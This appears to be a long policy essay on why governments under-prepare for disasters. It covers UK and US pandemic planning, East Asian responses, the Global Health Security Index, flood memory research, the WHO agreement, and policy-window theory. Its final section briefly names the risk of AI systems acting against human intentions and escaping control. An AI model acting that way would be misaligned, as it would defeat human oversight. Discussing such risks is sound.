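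Each scenario had its own programme. The programme for dangerous new diseases paid for four specialist centres, each with two beds for airborne infections. Public Health England expected to test and trace a few hundred people at most. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 also referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan, did not receive it, and doubts that it ever existed even on paper, as the plans Clarke studied did.

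Hallett concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told her that choosing the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than planning to manage deaths instead of preventing them. He had an interest in criticising the strategy, which he had inherited and left unchanged for 18 months. But he is probably right. Cygnus tested the country against influenza, the disease it had planned for, and Public Health England found that the country was not ready for influenza either.

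Officials had a reasonable case for putting influenza first. Experts throughout the Western world thought it was the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies team, said her staff lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. George Osborne, a former chancellor, said that, as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for people staying at home for months. Several government departments went further and called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

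Hallett rejects that last claim, and documents from before 2020 support her. WHO listed SARS and MERS among its priorities for urgent research in 2017 and 2018, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic. The British government's own files contained earlier evidence. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the public laboratory service, warned against assuming that another SARS outbreak could be controlled, and advised building up local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. Two years later, the Health Protection Agency reported that other countries had controlled SARS with contact tracing and quarantine, without a vaccine or a rapid test.

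A plan based on SARS might still have failed, because people with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill, while people with COVID-19 often did. But it would at least have given the country more laboratories and contact tracers in 2020, when the government had to build a mass testing and tracing system from nothing.

### Fourteen unfinished lessons

Ministers did respond to Cygnus. In February 2017, three years before COVID-19, Prime Minister Theresa May told a ministerial subcommittee that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The subcommittee sensibly agreed to consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, to study pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at "more radical measures" to control transmission.

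A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over the work in March. Its plan left out all three and concentrated on reorganising hospitals, managing bodies and drafting emergency laws. Hallett does not establish why. The work had begun with a question about stopping a virus and became a programme for coping with one, as the 2011 strategy would have led officials to expect.

The board was also short of staff. In August 2017 Hammond warned that a lack of resources at the health department was the main risk to the programme. The subcommittee did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. Scotland's board stopped meeting for seven months. In Northern Ireland, an official wrote in November 2019 that the civil emergencies team's position was "dire". By June 2020,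 work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

The government's account sounds better. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* states that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". That may be accurate, since an action can be taken forward without being finished. Some of the work was useful. According to a ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2020), the draft influenza bill gave ministers proposals they could quickly adapt for COVID-19.

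Brexit only partly explains the delay. Hallett points out that the board was going to miss its 2018 deadline anyway. Ministers also argued that the no-deal preparations had helped, because they left the government with about 15,000 extra staff, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. That is plausible, but these gains could not replace contact tracers or a quarantine plan.

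### Groupthink

Many witnesses to the inquiry blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. They included the former prime minister David Cameron, Osborne, and Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary for almost six years. This explanation is comfortable for people who held office because it spreads the blame. Two witnesses rejected it. One of them, Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public health institutions, said that people had known about the weaknesses for years.

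Hallett partly accepts the explanation but notes that the word only describes an outcome. Her evidence on how the government asked for advice is more informative. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the advisory group for new respiratory viruses, said that officials had filled the group's agenda with tasks, so its members had no time to consider the unexpected. Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the group, thought it should answer only the questions it received. If every committee works that way, questions that officials don't think to ask will go unanswered, however independent the scientists are.

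Outsiders could improve plans by challenging them. During Cygnus, officials asked Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives elsewhere. He refused, and they had to write a new procedure for such decisions. Hallett recommends using "red teams" of outsiders to find faults in plans, and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Red teams would probably have asked why the plan for a new disease stopped at 200 deaths, but they could not have completed the 14 unfinished lessons, which officials already knew about.

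### February 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its second set of findings, on decisions during the pandemic, in November 2025. In the *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". Scientific advisers knew by then that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing far more serious illness there than Chinese officials were reporting. Ministers were slow to react, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was ready. Forecasters elsewhere were still making the same mistake that winter, but unlike ministers, they were not responsible for ordering tests.

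According to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the inquiry found that the government might have avoided a lockdown altogether if it had introduced voluntary measures, such as social distancing and isolating households with symptoms, before 16 March. The government announced a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Modelling suggests that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of those in the first wave.

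That number depends on assumptions about what people would have done without the order, and many were already staying at home before it. It still suggests how much harm the lack of plans did. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that officials had no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear idea of what it would achieve, so ministers had to work this out while infections were doubling every few days.

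### Masks, tests and authority in the United States

The United States had a national stockpile, but it held far too few masks for a severe pandemic. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, and never replaced most of them. In March 2020, officials said the stockpile held about 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks. They thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95s.

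The stockpile's managers had a limited budget and many threats to cover. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget had gone to anthrax vaccine. The manufacturer lobbied for those purchases, and mask makers did not lobby on a comparable scale. Anthrax is a real danger, and the 2001 attacks killed five people, so the spending was not simply waste. But masks, unlike the vaccine, are useful against many diseases.

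The shortage of ventilators is stranger, because the government had foreseen it and paid for a solution. In 2010 it hired a small Californian company to design a cheap, portable ventilator, and it planned to buy up to 40,000. A larger manufacturer bought the company in 2012 and got out of the contract in 2014. The government found another supplier, but it had not delivered any of the new ventilators when COVID-19 arrived.

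The testing failure came mostly from rules and poor execution. The CDC designed its own test and began sending kits to state laboratories in early February 2020. Many laboratories found that the kits gave positive results on samples of clean water, which the CDC later traced to contamination and a design flaw. University and commercial laboratories could have made their own tests, but once the government declared a public health emergency, they first needed permission from the drug regulator. This rule was meant to prevent bad tests, but it left the country with hardly any tests. The regulator relaxed it on 29 February.

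Crimson Contagion would not have revealed this, because the exercise started on day 47 of the simulated outbreak, after laboratories had identified the virus. It revealed much more about problems with money and authority. Under a presidential directive, HHS could lead the response to a pandemic, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no funds to reimburse them. FEMA, the disaster agency, had both in a hurricane, but the law behind its disaster fund did not mention pandemics, and officials in the exercise were unsure whether a president could use the fund for one. State officials did not know whom to ask for supplies, and HHS and FEMA kept their information in separate computer systems.

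HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as anyone identified such a virus. In 2020, the White House waited until 24 February, five weeks after the first confirmed American case, to ask Congress for $2.5 billion. Congress provided $8.3 billion on 6 March. A week later, President Trump declared an emergency under the disaster law, and FEMA soon took over coordinating the response. So the legal problem could be solved, but officials went through the early weeks without the solution. The delay mattered because other countries were buying the same masks, as HHS had warned they would.

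HHS could not fairly be expected to fix all this in the five months between the exercise and the first case, because only Congress could change the law or the budget. It is harder to explain why the gaps were still there in 2019, since HHS had designed the exercise around problems it had noticed during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the later Ebola and Zika outbreaks.

### South Korea and Taiwan

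South Korea handled its MERS outbreak badly in 2015. It had 186 cases, many of them caught in crowded hospitals that the government at first refused to name, and 38 deaths. Afterwards it expanded isolation wards, built a network of public and private laboratories that could increase testing quickly, and created a fast way to approve tests in an emergency. It also gave investigators access to patients' phone and card records, a loss of privacy that some other democracies would not have accepted.

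On 17 December 2019, South Korean health officials held an exercise in which a family brought an unknown pneumonia home from China. Unlike the British and American exercises, it started with the first patients. According to Reuters, it helped the officials work out how to test for a new coronavirus.

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first COVID-19 case around 20 January 2020. A week later, South Korean officials met test manufacturers and promised quick approval, then authorised the first commercial test on 4 February. By the end of February, South Korea had tested more than 80,000 people. The CDC's published count for the United States was under 500, though it left out some state laboratories and people flown home from abroad.

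Taiwan learned from SARS, which killed dozens of people there in 2003 and led officials to seal a hospital with patients and staff inside. It set up a permanent command centre for epidemics, and on 31 December 2019 its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. South Korea recorded about 900, and the UK recorded more than 70,000, about 60 times South Korea's rate per person.

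According to Hallett, one of the most striking differences was that East Asian officials thought they could stop a virus if they had the right infrastructure, whereas British officials thought they could not. British officials had good reason for doubt, since they had eight specialist beds and no mass testing. But their doubt also helped keep them unequipped, because governments don't build laboratories for a strategy they think is impossible.

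Taiwan and South Korea could also control arrivals more easily than most countries, because Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed. New Zealand had an influenza plan and almost no experience of SARS, but it kept COVID-19 deaths to 25 in 2020 by shutting its border and locking down early. Canada had more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, even though SARS had killed 44 people there and its officials had written the 2006 pandemic scenario that Gardner describes. Taiwan's early success did not last. It was slow to vaccinate its oldest people, and most of its COVID-19 deaths came in 2022.

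### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by preparedness for epidemics. Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country. The questions covered prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. A panel of experts helped set the weights, and each country received a score out of 100.

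The 2019 Global Health Security Index warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. The UK also ranked first for rapid response. South Korea ranked ninth and New Zealand 35th, while Taiwan was not included.

The top-ranked countries handled COVID-19 much worse than their scores suggested, and Woolhouse called the index "a very poor indicator of outcomes". This was partly because the researchers could only count what a government had made public, such as laws, plans and laboratories. In Stoto and colleagues' terms, they measured capacities more than capabilities. A published influenza strategy could earn points even if it was years out of date. The index did record some American weaknesses, including poor access to health care and low public confidence in the government, but strong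 scores elsewhere outweighed them.

A few embarrassing cases do not show that the scores were useless on average. Researchers have to compare many countries to test that, but simply comparing reported deaths is misleading. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations, whom COVID-19 is more likely to kill, and count deaths more completely. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

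| Deaths per 100,000 people | Older, high-scoring country | Younger, low-scoring country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 240 | 30 |
| Actual | 240 | 120 |
| Expected, given the population's ages | 300 | 60 |
| Actual divided by expected | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The high-scoring country did eight times worse on reported deaths, but two and a half times better once the figures are corrected for missed deaths and age.

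In 2022 researchers published a study in the *Lancet* of the pandemic in 177 countries up to September 2021. They used estimates of actual infections instead of reported cases, and analysed infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as national income, population density and season, and death rates mainly for age. Countries' scores on the index had no meaningful link with either outcome, but countries where people had more trust in the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

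Trust could plausibly have such an effect, because people who trust officials are more likely to follow their advice, and people who trust their neighbours may think the sacrifice is worthwhile. But governments probably earn trust by handling earlier crises well, so trust may partly reflect competence. The finding is also of little immediate use to a health minister, who can't quickly raise public trust.

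Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the index in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They estimated each country's excess deaths during 2020 and 2021, including those that official counts had missed, and divided them by the number expected from the ages of its people, as in the table. After they adjusted for national income, countries with higher scores had lower ratios. Some of the researchers worked for the organisations behind the index, which is a reason to check the result but not to dismiss it.

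The *Lancet* researchers and Ledesma and colleagues both allowed for age and unreported infections. They differed mainly in what they tried to explain. Preparedness might slightly reduce both infections and the death rate among the infected, and those effects would be easier to detect in a single measure of deaths. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, and a stronger health system should reduce such deaths. The two teams also adjusted for different factors. Ledesma and colleagues, for example, did not adjust for population density or season, which affect infections.

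The favourable result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues did not find it with those from WHO or *The Economist*. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so modellers have to infer the number from other facts about the country, including its health care. If those facts also raise a country's score, part of the link between scores and deaths is circular.

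After adjusting for age and uncounted deaths, high-scoring countries may have done somewhat better than low-scoring ones, but the index seems to be almost no help in predicting which rich countries would do well. That is a serious weakness, because a British minister is more likely to compare the UK with South Korea than with Somalia. Hancock said he had taken comfort from being told that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world, so a high score may have been worse for him than no score.

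### What each view explains

The view that organisations plan for the wrong disaster explains the content of the British plans. Officials had two scenarios, each with its own staff and assumptions, and COVID-19 fitted neither. This view also explains how three sensible requests from ministers disappeared from a work plan within weeks. It explains much less about the United States, where HHS knew it needed money, masks and authority and had written this down.

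Weak incentives explain why people did not finish work they understood, such as refilling the American stockpile, closing the gaps in HHS's powers and acting on most of the 14 outstanding lessons from Cygnus. No minister lost an election because a board failed to meet for a year. Brexit showed that the British government could move thousands of staff to work on an uncertain danger when it had a deadline and faced political consequences. Weak incentives are a less convincing explanation in the case of the paper on South Korea, which would have cost almost nothing and offended nobody.

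British officials had put pandemic influenza at the top of the national risk register, so the claim that people treat rare risks as impossible fits them poorly. The research on experience fits better. Hallett thinks the mild pandemic of 2009 gave British governments a false sense of security, which is how Dillon and Tinsley would expect people to react to a near miss. South Korea and Taiwan had suffered from a coronavirus and prepared for another. However, South Korea's president had lost a lot of public support during the MERS outbreak, so her successors had a political reason to prepare as well as a vivid memory of it.

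Hindsight makes the choice of influenza look more foolish than it was, Event 201 look more prophetic, and five months seem like enough time to act on Crimson Contagion. But British officials already had recommendations on contact tracing and quarantine from 2005, and a request to study South Korea's methods from 2016. They could have acted on both without knowing which virus would come next, and at least the study would have been worth doing even if no virus had come.

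## Do disasters lead societies to prepare?

South Korea and Taiwan learned a lot from earlier coronavirus outbreaks, while Canada learned much less from SARS. These cases fit two different expectations. One is that societies learn from a disaster because it makes the danger visible and gives politicians a reason to spend money on preparing for it. The other is that the lesson and the funding both fade within a few years. Research on floods mostly supports the second expectation for households. Governments have a more mixed record, partly because laws and flood barriers can outlast the memory of the disaster that led to them.

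### How long people remember a flood

American homeowners decide every year whether to buy flood insurance, so their decisions show how their worry about floods changes over time. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) compares about 27 million yearly policies with 643 large floods over 18 years. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for homes that flood, so changes in the number of policies mostly reflect demand. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by up to 9% and then fell steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect.

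Most homeowners learn little from a new flood that they could not have learned from their town's decades of flood records and public risk maps. News coverage seems to have more influence. People whose community had stayed dry also bought more insurance if they shared a local television market with a flooded one. Their response was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. It did not depend on how far away the flood was or whether the two communities had similar flood histories.

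Some of the decline may come from people moving rather than forgetting, since people who lived through a flood leave and newcomers never experienced it. Gallagher found that insurance returned to its old level faster in growing communities, as this explanation predicts, but the data did not show which households had dropped their policies. Dropping a policy is also not always a mistake, because most premiums were 30% to 40% above the average damage the government expected.

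Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked for the same pattern over a much longer period. They chose seven great floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They identified 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before one of these floods or the 50 years after it, and measured how high each stood above the nearest watercourse. In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, they built about as low as they had before the flood. The researchers think caution lasted only while people who had seen the flood were alive to talk about it.

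There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The researchers used the rest of the Czech lands as a control area, but new settlements there moved uphill even more than those along the Vltava. They reply that many of the floods also struck the control area, which is plausible but leaves them without an unflooded area for comparison. In a smaller set of 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, the share founded inside the zones did not differ significantly overall before and after floods. Founders may also have remembered the danger but decided that daily access to water mattered more than avoiding a great flood that might come once in several generations.

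Physical reminders may help societies remember disasters. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* describes 16 floods in those two years, of which only one, the Magdalena Flood, survived in public memory. It was the first flood for which people in the German lands put up large numbers of flood marks and plaques. Nobody put up marks in Prague for the Candlemas Flood of 1342. But the Magdalena Flood may have got its plaques because it was especially destructive, in which case people might have remembered it without them.

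A government can also make protection the default, so that it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In 1953 a North Sea storm killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. In response, the Dutch spent more than forty years building barriers and raising dikes, and most of the people living behind them now were born after the storm. Dutch law sets safety standards for the dikes and provides a fund to maintain them. A family with flood insurance has to renew it every year, whereas a future Dutch government would have to change the law to stop maintaining the dikes.

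### American money after COVID-19

Public-health specialists describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding and attention rise after an outbreak and then fall. COVID-19 should have been harder to neglect than any other pandemic in the past century. In September 2021, the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, tests, protective equipment and disease surveillance. That was about 1.4% of the roughly $4.6 trillion Congress had provided to deal with COVID-19 and its economic effects.

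The plan would have cost about $6.5 billion a year over ten years. The lower estimate of the expected loss from a COVID-scale pandemic is $77 billion a year, so the plan would have broken even by preventing about 8.5% of that loss. Congress did not fund it. In March 2022 the administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years, and Congress did not provide that either. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that created a permanent pandemic office in the White House, but with little new money.

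Fading memory poorly explains these decisions, because COVID-19 was still killing thousands of Americans a week in early 2022. Many Republicans wanted to know what agencies had done with earlier pandemic money before approving more, and both parties had other priorities. The neglect started during the emergency, so it fits the flood insurance data less well than it fits the view that politicians gain little from preparing.

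The Trump administration then cut existing programmes. In March 2025 HHS cancelled about $11.4 billion in grants to states and local bodies, mostly left over from COVID-19, and said it would not keep spending on a pandemic that had ended. In Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm*, Erin Abramsohn, a former CDC official, says states and communities have lost the same amount since January 2025. That figure probably overstates the lasting damage, because a court blocked part of the cancellation and some of the money would have run out anyway. But states had been using the money for laboratories and disease tracking as well as for COVID-19.

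In August 2025 HHS began ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that these vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months, but protection against severe illness and death was much stronger. The main attraction of mRNA for pandemic preparedness is speed. Moderna gave its COVID-19 vaccine to the first trial volunteer about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. HHS said it would put the money into other methods, including vaccines made from whole viruses, which usually take longer to produce.

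The technology survived the cuts. HHS let some late-stage contracts finish, and the US drug regulator approved Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the announcement, according to BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026). This helps preparedness because a company that sells an influenza vaccine every winter has factories and staff it could use in a pandemic. But the company has little commercial reason to develop a vaccine against a virus that may never spread among people, so governments and charities have to pay for most of that work. HHS cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird-flu vaccine in May 2025, and CEPI, an international vaccine foundation, later agreed to provide up to $54 million for a trial.

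Congress resisted some of the cuts and gave the CDC about $9.1 billion for fiscal 2026, almost the same as the year before. Yet by May 2026 the agency had about 3,600 (28%) fewer staff than in late 2024, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*. Common Dreams' *Trump and RFK Jr.'s Gutting of CDC 'Should Terrify Everyone,' Advocates Say* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the centre responsible for diseases such as Ebola had lost nearly 300 people, about 17% of its staff.

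### Britain and the European Union

The British government has learned more from COVID-19, though not consistently. In 2022 it sold a vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire that had received more than £200 million of public money but had not yet made any vaccine. In early 2023 it closed a huge testing laboratory in Leamington Spa that had opened only in 2021. But it also signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna, which built a factory in Oxfordshire that could make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. In 2025 the government promised £1 billion for new biosecurity laboratories, but the main site will not be fully open until the late 2030s, so several later governments will have to keep paying for it.

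In January 2025 the government accepted most of the recommendations in Hallett's first report, at least in part, but did not commit to the independent statutory body she wanted to oversee preparations. That autumn it held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, which involved every main government department and the devolved governments. The imaginary disease was an enterovirus, from the group that includes polio, so officials could not simply reuse their influenza plan. The exercise also started with the emergence of the virus and an attempt to contain it, which Exercise Cygnus had skipped. These are improvements, but Cygnus also produced a sensible list of lessons, and whether the improvements last depends on what the government does with the new ones.

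The European Union's main health programme went through both panic and neglect within a single budget period. In May 2020, the European Commission proposed €9.4 billion for the programme over seven years. In July the leaders of the member states cut this to €1.7 billion, and in November the European Parliament negotiated an increase to €5.1 billion. In February 2024 the leaders cut it by €1 billion, partly to make room for aid to Ukraine. That was a defensible choice in a war, but a health fund that governments can use for other emergencies will tend to shrink between pandemics.

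Even so, the EU is better equipped than it was in 2019. It set up a health emergency authority in 2021 and gave its disease agency more powers in 2022. In 2023 it signed contracts that reserve factory capacity for up to 325 million vaccine doses a year, at a cost of up to €160 million a year. Unlike stockpiled masks, this capacity doesn't expire, and manufacturers can use it to make vaccines against more than one virus. For the budget that starts in 2028, the Commission has proposed €10.7 billion for civil protection and health emergencies combined.

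### The WHO agreement and its unfinished annex

In 2021 a panel advising the G20 recommended a global fund that would raise $10 billion a year to prepare for pandemics. The World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund in 2022. By the end of 2024, the fund had awarded $885 million to projects in 75 countries, less than a tenth of what the panel wanted for a single year. The grants still address one of the main weaknesses in the world's defences by paying for laboratories, surveillance and trained staff in poorer countries.

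In 2024, WHO's members revised the rules on reporting outbreaks. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) calls the changes significant, and they took effect for most countries in September 2025. WHO's members also agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a new treaty, and they adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. They were able to adopt it by postponing the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

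Under the annex, countries where a new virus appears would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of what they make in a pandemic for WHO to distribute, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries want guarantees because rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses in 2021. Countries with large drug industries drew a different lesson from COVID-19 and worry that strict conditions will slow research or drive companies away.

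Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (WHO, 2026). After a ninth round of talks in November, negotiators reported progress on both halves of the trade and planned three more rounds for early 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). The new deadline is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect, so it will probably not bind anyone until at least eight years after COVID-19 began.

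The United States will not be among the first to ratify it, having completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) blames WHO for declaring an emergency too slowly, praising China despite signs that it was hiding information, and failing to reform afterwards. The first complaint has some merit, since WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January. But leaving makes it harder to get earlier warnings. Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) reports that American officials had not settled how to replace the data the United States was losing from other countries. The administration has since proposed spending about $2 billion a year on its own surveillance network, far more than the United States used to pay WHO.

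The United States has also dissolved USAID, the agency that ran most of its health programmes abroad, as KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health* describes. It is replacing the programmes with agreements under which poorer countries pay a growing share. Some African governments have started to respond by promising more domestic funding, joint purchasing of medicines and shared laboratories, according to allAfrica's *CPHIA 2026 Closes in Addis Ababa* (2026). The report comes from a conference, and the promises were meant to make that conference look successful, so it is better evidence of intentions than of actual funding.

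### Reactors and the ozone layer

COVID-19 harmed every country, and their governments have spent five years on an agreement that nobody can yet sign. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, governments agreed on two binding conventions in five months. The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation for such differences in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that policy changes when three "streams" come together:

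- a problem that officials can no longer ignore
- a solution that specialists have already worked out
- favourable politics, such as a change of government or a shift in public mood

When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly, and somebody has to be ready to get the solution adopted before the window closes. A disaster supplies only the problem. Airlines could install reinforced cockpit doors so quickly in 2001 because the solution already existed.

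| Event | Harm across borders | Existing body | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Voluntary guidelines and inspections |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Worldwide | UN Environment Programme | Binding limits on chemicals in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | IAEA | Two binding conventions in five months |
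| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | IAEA | Non-binding action plan and declaration |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Worldwide | WHO | Agreement adopted in 2025, annex unfinished |

The three nuclear accidents are useful to compare because the same agency dealt with all of them. Three Mile Island exposed faults in American regulation, which the United States could fix by itself, and American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden before the Soviet Union disclosed the accident. One of the 1986 conventions therefore requires countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other covers emergency help.

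Diplomats could work so fast because the IAEA had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects after Three Mile Island. Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government had caused the outrage, also helped by publicly proposing an early-warning system within three weeks of the accident. The conventions also required very little of governments. Reporting an accident causes a government some embarrassment, whereas the pandemic annex would require it to share vaccines that its own voters may want. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994 and has no penalties.

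After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require existing reactors to meet stricter standards. The United States and Russia were among the countries that objected, and in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Governments began acting to protect the ozone layer before scientists reported a hole in it, although people often describe the case as a response to a frightening discovery. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer, had already researched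 substitutes when it came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Governments agreed to the first limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and have since phased out about 98% of the chemicals it controls.

The ozone hole may have mattered less than the story suggests. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that it did not drive the talks, because scientists had not yet established what caused it. The hole surely helped with public opinion and with the stricter limits that followed in 1990, but most of the institutions and the draft solution existed before it was discovered.

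Kingdon's theory has the same weakness as the list of six biases, since almost any success looks in hindsight like three streams meeting. These five cases are also famous ones, not a random sample. The theory is still useful because it suggests drafting the solution before the disaster. WHO's members had asked in 1995 for a revision of the rules on reporting outbreaks, but the work went slowly until SARS appeared. They adopted the new rules in 2005, only two years after the outbreak. However, the pandemic annex shows that having an institution in place is not enough. WHO has held the meetings and provided the experts, but it cannot make governments agree.

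### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks that stories of neglect can make people too pessimistic. He argues that when people predict a disaster, they tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid it, which he calls "sleepwalk bias". One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will react to it. Another is that people confuse predictions with warnings. "This will happen" and "this will happen unless we act" sound alike, but only the first is wrong if people act and the disaster doesn't come.

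A forecast of disaster can therefore lead people to act in ways that keep it from coming true. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die of COVID-19 if nobody did anything to stop it. The team said such inaction was unlikely. Governments imposed lockdowns, people stayed at home, and critics later cited the numbers as a failed prediction.

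The year-2000 computer problem is Schubert's best example. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate interest, reject valid cards or shut down equipment. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Yardeni was partly right about the danger but badly underestimated the repair effort.

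The Y2K faults that remained show that there was some danger, although many people concluded that there had never been any. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated women's ages because of the date change and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing late, spent much less, and had few serious problems. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they relied less on old computer systems and benefited from software that suppliers had fixed elsewhere. It still suggests that the countries that spent the most could have left many minor systems alone and repaired them if they failed.

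Successful prevention is hard to tell from a false alarm because no disaster follows in either case. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and a real danger would certainly cause a disaster if left alone. The government pays for repairs that work nine times out of ten, and no disaster follows. The official should then lower the estimate only to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). Someone who forgets about the repairs will lower it to zero and may refuse to pay next time. Voters who rarely notice preparedness spending are likely to make this mistake.

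Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without prevention. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs, and by 2065 it had lost about two-thirds of its ozone. The ozone case also fits Schubert's claim about pessimism, because Benedick wrote that well-informed observers had long thought a treaty impossible. But he had a reason to remember it that way, since his achievement is more impressive if the task had looked hard.

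Schubert claims only that people overestimate sleepwalking on average, and accepts that it happens. Critics of the idea point to overfishing and climate change, where people heard the warnings and much of the damage came anyway. Examples chosen by either side prove little. A fair test would collect warnings as they were made, record how much action people expected others to take, and compare that with what those others later did. Schubert had no such sample.

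The year-2000 problem and the ozone layer were also unusually favourable cases. Programmers had a fixed deadline, and a bank that ignored it would have lost its own money and customers. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. A health minister preparing for a pandemic has neither a deadline nor a commercial reason to hurry.

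## How seriously the public and governments take AI catastrophe

An official deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe has even less evidence than a pandemic planner, because no such catastrophe has happened. The two main dangers are that people could use AI to cause mass death and that AI systems could act against human intentions and escape control. In 2026 polls, most Americans said these dangers worried them, but far fewer voters ranked AI among the most important issues. By that autumn, most of what the US government had done about the dangers was voluntary or temporary.

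### What people say they believe

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about the danger of AI in September 2026, while current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were publicly warning that it could kill everyone. The table draws on The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reports a poll for Politico; CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*; and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

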